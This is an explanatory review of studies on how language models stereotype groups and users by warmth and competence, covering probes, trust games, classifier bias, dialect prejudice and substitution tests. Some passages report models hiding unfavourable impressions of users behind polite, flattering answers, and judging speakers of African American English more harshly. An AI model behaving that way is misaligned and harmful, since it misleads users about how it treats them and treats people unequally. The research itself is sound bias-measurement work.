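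The method also distinguishes how a model rates a group on a trait from how often it mentions that trait. ChatGPT described women as about as sociable as men, but it mentioned sociability more often for women and assertiveness more often for men. Nicolas and Caliskan report a similar difference among Americans, who give doctors and nurses similar ratings for warmth and competence but, when describing them freely, talk mostly about nurses' warmth and doctors' competence. Averaging trait scores alone could easily hide such a difference.

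The models and people tended to mention the same kinds of content most often, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 between their frequencies. These correlations are based on averages over all 87 categories, though, so a model could score as high while describing particular groups quite differently from people. The models matched people much less well in how favourable their answers were, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.27. Human descriptions tended to be negative, while ChatGPT's and Mixtral's were positive on average and Llama 3's were about neutral.

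Asking a model for 50 words gives researchers plenty of material, but its later answers differ from its earlier ones. Sociability accounted for 7.8 per cent of ChatGPT's first answers and 17.5 per cent of its fiftieth. Short replies, which users see more often, may therefore contain a different mix of stereotypes than the full lists do. Single words are easier to sort than sentences because they contain no negation or sarcasm, but few people ask a chatbot for a list of single words.

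Asking a model to write stories is closer to normal use than asking it for ratings. *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys*, a master's thesis (Ostrow, 2024), compared the two methods for seven gender and sexual orientation groups. In the ratings, women scored high on warmth and men on competence, while bisexual and nonbinary people had middling to low scores. The stories contained similar themes although the prompts did not mention stereotypes, and descriptions of bisexual and nonbinary people often focused on hardship. In this study, the ratings gave a fair indication of what the models wrote in stories. But the ratings for men differed from those in an earlier study of GPT-3.5, perhaps because the prompts differed or the model had changed.

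### Reading a model's internal activity

All these methods depend on what a model writes, and companies train chatbots to be polite, which may hide the stereotypes a model holds. Deas and McKeown got around this by training linear probes on the internal activations of three small models. They call what the probes detect an "artificial impression" of the user, to avoid suggesting that models perceive people as humans do.

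For comparison, they also asked each model directly about the writers of the messages it had generated. When the prompt presented the writer as the person asking ("me"), the answers matched the intended trait only 48 to 52 per cent of the time for warmth and 52 to 57 per cent for competence, which is close to guessing. The models mostly described the user as warm and competent. When the question was about the author of a text, accuracy for warmth rose to 62 to 81 per cent.

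The probes were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time for warmth and 75 to 85 per cent for competence, so a model may detect rudeness or poor spelling even when it answers politely. Versions of the models trained only to predict text did not necessarily lean towards flattery, which suggests that the later training that turns them into chatbots may be the cause.

To test whether these impressions are related to what a model writes, Deas and McKeown applied the probes to 2,000 real messages and examined the model's replies. A larger model rated the replies higher in quality when the probes scored the writer as warm or competent. Their regression implies that a reply to a message scored as certainly competent would contain a third to a half as many hedging words as a reply to one scored as certainly incompetent.

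This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the impression caused the difference. Clear writing could explain both, because it makes a question easier to answer well and makes the writer seem competent. Researchers could test the cause by changing the internal numbers the probe uses, keeping the message the same, and comparing the replies.

The evidence about a social group is stronger. Deas and McKeown used pairs of texts with matching content, one in African American Language and the other in the English typical of White Americans. The probes rated the writers of the African American Language texts as less competent and, to a smaller extent, less warm. Since the content was the same, the dialect must explain most of the gap. The models helped create the link between the dialect and incompetence, because the messages they wrote for "incompetent" users contained slang and informal spellings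 that overlap with features of the dialect.

### What a warm player gets back

An economic game can show how traits affect a model's predictions about people. In the trust game, player A has $10 and sends some of it to player B, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and B decides how much to return. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked 20 models what share B would return.

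The test runs in rounds. A program gives the model five past exchanges, and the model predicts the share that B will return in a new one. The program then generates five new exchanges with returns based on that prediction, gives them to the model and repeats the question. Each round passes on only five exchanges, so the influence of the starting figures fades, and after about 20 rounds the predictions settle around the model's default. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the results of real games, in which people return 37 per cent on average.

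Yan and colleagues then described player A to GPT-4.1 as high or low in warmth and in competence. They summarise the results with

r = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC

where r is the share returned, and W and C are 1 if the trait is high and 0 if it is low.

| Player A | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Low warmth | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| High warmth | 34.5% | 44.8% |

Warmth raised the predicted return by 16 percentage points for an incompetent player and 25 for a competent one. Competence added less than 2 points for a cold player and about 10 for a warm one. Yan and colleagues connect this with the finding in social psychology that warmth takes priority over competence when people judge others.

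The game probably exaggerates the difference. The description of the warm and competent player mentions "profound benevolence", which is clearly relevant to how generously others might respond, while professional achievement has much less to do with sharing money. In Koch and colleagues' games, perceived ability was the best predictor when people bet on someone solving a puzzle, and GPT-4.1 might well give competence more weight in a game like that.

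Yan and colleagues also call the result trustworthiness, but the descriptions are of player A, who sends the money first. The figures therefore measure how well GPT-4.1 expects other people to treat a warm person, not whether it expects that person to be honest.

The equation also worked for real people. GPT-4.1 rated Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, which gives a predicted return of 30 per cent. It rated Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90, which gives 43 per cent. Across all the people and occupations tested, the equation explained 81 per cent of the variation in GPT-4.1's answers in the game. The same model supplied both the trait ratings and the answers, so this result shows that the model is consistent but doesn't show that it predicts how people would treat Musk or Gandhi. Yan and colleagues treat GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for human players because its default expectation resembles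 theirs, but a model can match the human average and still be wrong about how people respond to particular players.

### Where the methods agree and clash

The results agree most on gender. Women were associated with more warmth and men with more competence in the wording of North American posts and in Ostrow's ratings, and ChatGPT's choice of subjects showed a similar pattern. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that the stereotype is in the models and not only in the way researchers measure it.

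Results differ on how negative the models are. Chatbots are mostly positive about everyone in direct ratings and free descriptions, but probes found unfavourable impressions in the same models. The Llama 3 version without chatbot training gave neutral descriptions. A chatbot's average tone is therefore a poor measure of bias. Differences between groups are more informative. For example, ChatGPT described poor people less favourably than rich people on most kinds of content.

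Whether warmth or competence matters more depends on the task. In the trust game, warmth mattered far more. In the regional study, ratings differed more on competence than on warmth, and the job choices favoured economically larger regions. These results are compatible, because an employer and a player in a sharing game need different things from people. But a researcher who had used only one of these tests could have concluded that models' judgements depend mainly on warmth, or mainly on competence.

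### Is matching people accurate or harmful?

A model that reproduced American stereotypes perfectly would get the worst possible score on StereoSet but would match the human answers perfectly in Nicolas and Caliskan's study. Both assessments can be right because the two studies use different questions to test the model.

Nicolas and Caliskan asked what most Americans would say, so a model that reports a common stereotype answers correctly. A model also needs to know common stereotypes, such as that elderly people are kind but incapable, to detect them in people's writing and to simulate human behaviour, including prejudice.

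Di and colleagues asked for the model's own default impression. Surveys of stereotypes record only beliefs, so an answer can agree with a survey and still be inaccurate. Richer regions may have better schools, so the competence ratings could reflect real differences. But the ratings followed a region's total economic output (0.81) more closely than its income per person (0.68), and total output depends heavily on how many people live there. With only 31 regions, the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that the ratings partly reflect a region's prominence rather than its residents' ability.

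Even an accurate regional average would be a bad reason to choose between two candidates with the same qualifications. Region might predict something that the application leaves out, but the candidate would still be rejected because of facts about other people. The problem is worse because the models ranked regions for jobs similarly, with an average correlation of 0.85. An applicant whom one company's model rejects because of where they come from would probably fare no better with another's.

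The harm from a chatbot's impression of its user depends on what the impression changes. Deas and McKeown point out that a tutor should adapt to what a student knows, so simpler explanations may help a beginner. But if a model gives vaguer answers to someone who writes in African American Language, it is responding to a stereotype about the dialect rather than to anything the person asked for.

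## Testing a trait scorer for unequal treatment of groups

A researcher who uses a trait scorer to compare how a chatbot portrays two groups assumes that the scorer treats both groups alike. Errors that depend on the group don't average out over many stories, and they can hide a real bias or create a false one.

### How errors change the gap between groups

Suppose a scorer flags sentences that present someone as low in competence. It correctly flags 70 per cent of these sentences and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If 20 of 100 sentences about engineers present them as low in competence, the scorer flags 14 of those and 16 of the other 80, for a total of 30. If 30 of 100 sentences about nurses do so, it flags 21 of those and 14 of the other 70, for a total of 35. The scorer therefore reports a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups, when the true gap is 10.

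If p is the true share of low sentences, s the share of them that the scorer catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When s and f are the same for both groups, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f), which is 0.5 here. The comparison understates the bias but gets its direction right.

Unequal errors are worse. The next table keeps s at 70 per cent and changes the other figures.

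| True share: engineers / nurses | Wrongly flagged: engineers / nurses | Reported share: engineers / nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 30% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 35% |
| 20% / 20% | 20% / 30% | 30% / 38% |
| 30% / 20% | 20% / 30% | 35% / 38% |

In the second row, the chatbot treats both groups the same, but the scorer reports a gap of 8 points. In the third row, the chatbot describes engineers as incompetent more often, but the scorer reports the opposite. Scoring more stories doesn't correct these errors, and it makes the wrong results look more certain.

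A researcher who knows the error rates can work back to the true share:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

For the nurses in the second row, this gives (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 20 per cent, which is correct. But applying the engineers' error rate to both groups would give 36 per cent for nurses and 20 per cent for engineers. This would double the false gap, so the correction must use each group's own error rates.

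### From annotators to classifiers

The people who label the training data may be one source of unequal errors. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for the influence of warmth and competence stereotypes at three stages of building hate speech classifiers, programs that decide whether a post attacks a group. Detecting hate speech is a different task from rating traits, but both depend on how people read a writer's attitude.

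The researchers first asked 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The participants then read 56 posts, seven about each group, and marked the ones they considered hate speech. For each extra point of competence they gave a group, on a scale from 1 to 8, they marked 3 per cent more posts about it as hate speech. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The competence effect is small, about 23 per cent across the whole scale, and the researchers had chosen posts that earlier annotators disagreed about. But it appeared even though every participant had read the same definition of hate speech and passed a short test on it.

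The second study used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 trained research assistants had labelled. Davani and colleagues had no record of these annotators' own stereotypes, so they estimated how each group is stereotyped in ordinary English by measuring how close its name was to lists of warmth and competence words in word vectors built from Wikipedia. The assistants agreed more about posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as warm or competent. But they labelled posts as hateful more often when the groups mentioned were stereotyped as incompetent, whereas the untrained participants had done so less often for groups they thought incompetent. Training may have made the assistants more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or Gab's users may attack those groups more. The study can't separate these explanations, because the labels are its only evidence of how hateful a post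 is.

Finally, the researchers used these labels to train three classifiers, each 100 times on different random parts of the data. Two were BERT and RoBERTa, neural networks already trained on large amounts of text, and the third used only word frequencies. All three flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. For example, BERT flagged every harmless post containing "bisexual" but hardly any containing "Buddhist".

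The results for missed hate speech differed between classifiers. BERT and the word-frequency classifier missed more of it when the target was stereotyped as incompetent, while RoBERTa missed less. An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), tested only BERT and reported the pattern for both kinds of error, so a result from one classifier may not hold for others.

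The word-frequency classifier learned about the groups only from the labelled posts, so those posts are enough to produce the pattern. The annotators' stereotypes could be responsible, but the pattern could also arise when every label is correct, because a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate if hateful posts often mention that group. BERTweet receives the target's name with each post, so it could similarly learn from W&C-Sent that posts about a certain target are usually hostile.

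### Did the trait raters set their views aside?

Ayesh and colleagues told the annotators of W&C-Sent to keep their own views of the targets out of their scores, but the published results don't show whether the annotators did so. High agreement would not show it either, since annotators can agree because they share an opinion of the target.

Researchers could find out by borrowing the questionnaire from the first hate speech study. After rating the posts, annotators would say how honest, friendly and capable they personally think each target is. The researchers would then check whether people who like Hillary Clinton gave milder ratings than other people to the same accusations against her. If the instruction worked, the two groups' ratings should be almost the same. A limited version of this test may already be possible, because Ayesh and colleagues recorded the annotators' gender. If the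 released ratings can be linked to gender, anyone could compare how men and women rated the posts about women.

This check can't detect a stereotype that all the annotators share. To detect that, researchers have to randomly assign which group a post is about, so that some people rate a post about women and others rate the same post about men.

A 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, described in *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), similarly tested the effect of party names. Ten people judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. Each statement carried a randomly chosen party name or none. People judged statements to be more positive about immigration when they carried the Greens' name and less positive when they carried the far-right Freedom Party's name. The names of two centrist parties made no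 difference. Changing a name can therefore change how people label a text, at least when they have strong expectations about that name.

### Keeping the sentence and changing the person

Researchers can test software in the same way, using what is called a substitution test. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran an early large test on 219 programs entered in a competition to rate the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. They wrote 11 sentence templates, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", and filled the gap with "my mom" or "my dad", or with first names common among African Americans or European Americans. This produced 8,640 sentences. A fair program should give the same score whichever person the sentence mentions.

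Most of the programs didn't. The table shows how many gave consistently higher scores to sentences with each kind of name.

| What the program rated | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive feeling overall | 4 | 29 | 3 |

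The consistent differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03, although in the gender comparison changing one word could move a score by as much as 0.34. A difference of 0.03 would hardly affect a decision about one tweet, but it could produce a spurious difference between two groups when scores are averaged over thousands of tweets.

A program that shows no significant difference between groups can still be unfair. In the anger test for gender, such programs changed their scores by about 0.04 on average, up or down, when the person's gender changed. This was more than twice as much as the programs with a consistent bias. The increases and decreases cancelled out, so a substitution test should report the size of the individual changes as well as their average. Most of the programs with no significant difference were also poor at rating real tweets.

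Gender also tended to make more difference in sentences without emotion words, such as "I saw ___ in the market." A program seems to rely most on who is mentioned when the sentence contains few other clues. This is a concern for trait scorers because many posts in W&C-Sent express a trait only indirectly.

### Party names and language models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the 200 Austrian statements to four language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model labelled every statement five times, once without a party name and once with each of four party names. Adding the Greens' name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and the centre-left Social Democrats' name made them 6.7 points more likely. The Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to call a statement negative. Unlike the human coders, the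 models also reacted to the centrist parties.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. Ayesh and colleagues' prompts also tell models how to treat the target, so researchers should test whether such instructions work before relying on them.

The effect also depended on the topic. With 200 other Austrian statements, mostly on less divisive subjects, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic differences between the parties. A scorer could therefore pass a substitution test on uncontroversial sentences and fail it on arguments about elections and abortion, which make up much of W&C-Sent.

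These experiments changed the supposed speaker, whereas a test for a trait scorer would change the person or group the text is about. The models are also old. But the effect extends beyond Austrian parties. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news release, reports that language models judged identical texts differently depending on who they were told had written them, with a strong bias against Chinese authors. The release recommends asking each question twice, with and without the source.

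### When a swap changes the meaning

Scoring the same sentence differently for different parties can be correct. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." The Greens would probably mean this as an offer of help and the Freedom Party as a demand for restrictions, so a reader who takes the party's name into account understands the sentence better than one who ignores it.

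The same problem would arise with many posts in W&C-Sent. The complaint that women are half of the population but hold only 17 per cent of the seats in Congress becomes false if the target is changed to men. An accusation that Clinton hides her emails refers to a real controversy, but with Donald Trump's name it might look like a joke or a mistake. It would be unfair to expect a scorer to give the original and swapped versions of these posts the same ratings. Swapping the target works much better in the "grown ups" post, because asking everyone who does *not* believe in a god to leave would be nearly the same insult.

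Human ratings can help to identify bad swaps, as long as different people rate each version. But the average ratings can differ either because the swap changed the meaning or because the raters share a stereotype. Researchers can't separate these causes with statistics, so someone has to read both versions and try to name a fact that changes the meaning, which is easy for Clinton's emails. If nobody can name one, researchers should suspect the raters as well as the scorer of stereotyping.

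### Changing the dialect

Researchers can also leave out any mention of a group and change only the way someone speaks. This matters for a scorer that reads stories, because it might judge characters by the dialect they speak.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics method in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English (which Deas and McKeown call African American Language) and in standardised American English. In one part of the study, the texts had matching meanings, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers then compared the adjectives each model associated with the speakers of each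 dialect.

For GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly associated with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, so this training seems to have changed how the models describe a named group without removing the prejudice against its dialect. A test that only swaps group names could miss that prejudice.

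Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make hypothetical decisions about the speakers. The models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convicted them of crimes more often and sentenced them to death more often in murder cases. The results show that the associations affect the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they use to describe speakers.

Rewriting a text in another dialect can change more than the dialect. In African American English, "I be so happy" means that the speaker is regularly happy, which the standard English version only implies. Translations also tend to tidy up spelling. But Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general dislike of dialects nor a dislike of any departure from standard English adequately explained their results. Several features of the dialect, including this use of "be", were each enough to trigger the stereotypes.

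More recent models show the same bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated 2,019 pairs of matched tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the tweets in African American English lower for intelligence, politeness and articulateness, and higher for aggression. The prompts asked about the tweet's content, so some of the difference may reflect the writing rather than the writer. A model could call any informal tweet inarticulate, for example, but informality explains the higher aggression ratings less well.

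The bias grew when the prompt included both versions of a tweet, though not consistently across other versions of Llama. It also grew when the prompt named the dialect, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models describe African Americans favorably when asked about them directly. This may be because models associate the name of a dialect, unlike the name of a race, with common complaints about "bad English".

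Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the bias for several traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but less consistently when it was given two. A developer who tested the repaired model only on single tweets would overestimate its fairness. These models aren't among the newest, so the study doesn't show how strong the bias is in current chatbots.

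A shortage of training text in African American Language may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites a finding that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are about 4 per cent less accurate on texts in the dialect.

### A procedure for trait scorers

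These studies suggest the following test for a scorer of trust, sociability and competence:

1. Choose real posts whose meaning survives a change of target, and change any pronouns or hashtags that would give away the original one.
2. Write a version of each post for every group, and one with a neutral target such as "these people".
3. Score each version separately with the same prompt, because showing two versions together can change the result.
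4. For each post, subtract one group's score from the other's. Report the average difference with its margin of error, and the share of posts whose label changed, separately for each trait.
5. Give the versions to human raters at random, and look closely at any post that they rate differently for different groups.
6. Take posts that people actually wrote about each group, and work out s and f for each group from human labels.

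Kondapally and colleagues summarise differences like those in step 4 with Cohen's d:

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

If changing the target lowers the competence score by 0.2 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 0.5. If the scorer's reaction varies more from post to post and the standard deviation is 2, d is only 0.1. Researchers should also report the average difference in points, since a tiny but consistent difference can have a large d.

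Step 6 is necessary because a scorer that rated every post as incompetent would pass a substitution test. Real posts about two groups may also differ in ways that a swap removes, such as how often the writers are sarcastic. But only the substitution test could reveal a stereotype that the annotators and the scorer share, because the error rates are measured against the annotators' labels.

W&C-Sent has too few posts about most groups for step 6, with only 36 pairs on nonreligious people and 40 on environmentalists. If half of the 36 pairs are low in competence, a researcher has 18 for estimating s and 18 for estimating f. With the rates from the engineers and nurses example, the 95 per cent margins of error are about 21 points for s and 18 for f. For environmentalists, the margins are about 20 and 18 points. Only women have enough pairs for a useful estimate, with margins of about 7 and 6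 points.

With margins this wide, the correction for scoring errors is useless. Suppose the scorer flags 38 per cent of a chatbot's sentences about nonreligious people. Its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2 to 38 per cent. Even if the researcher knew that s was exactly 70 per cent, the true share of low-competence sentences could be between zero and about 53 per cent.

A researcher needs about 290 harmless posts per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a scorer wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless posts about one group and 30 per cent about another. If half of all posts are harmless, the researcher must rate about 580 posts per group, but W&C-Sent has only 494 for its four social groups combined. The labels for these groups are also noisier than those for politicians. A researcher comparing a chatbot's portrayals of two groups will therefore need new human ratings,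 preferably of the chatbot's own stories.
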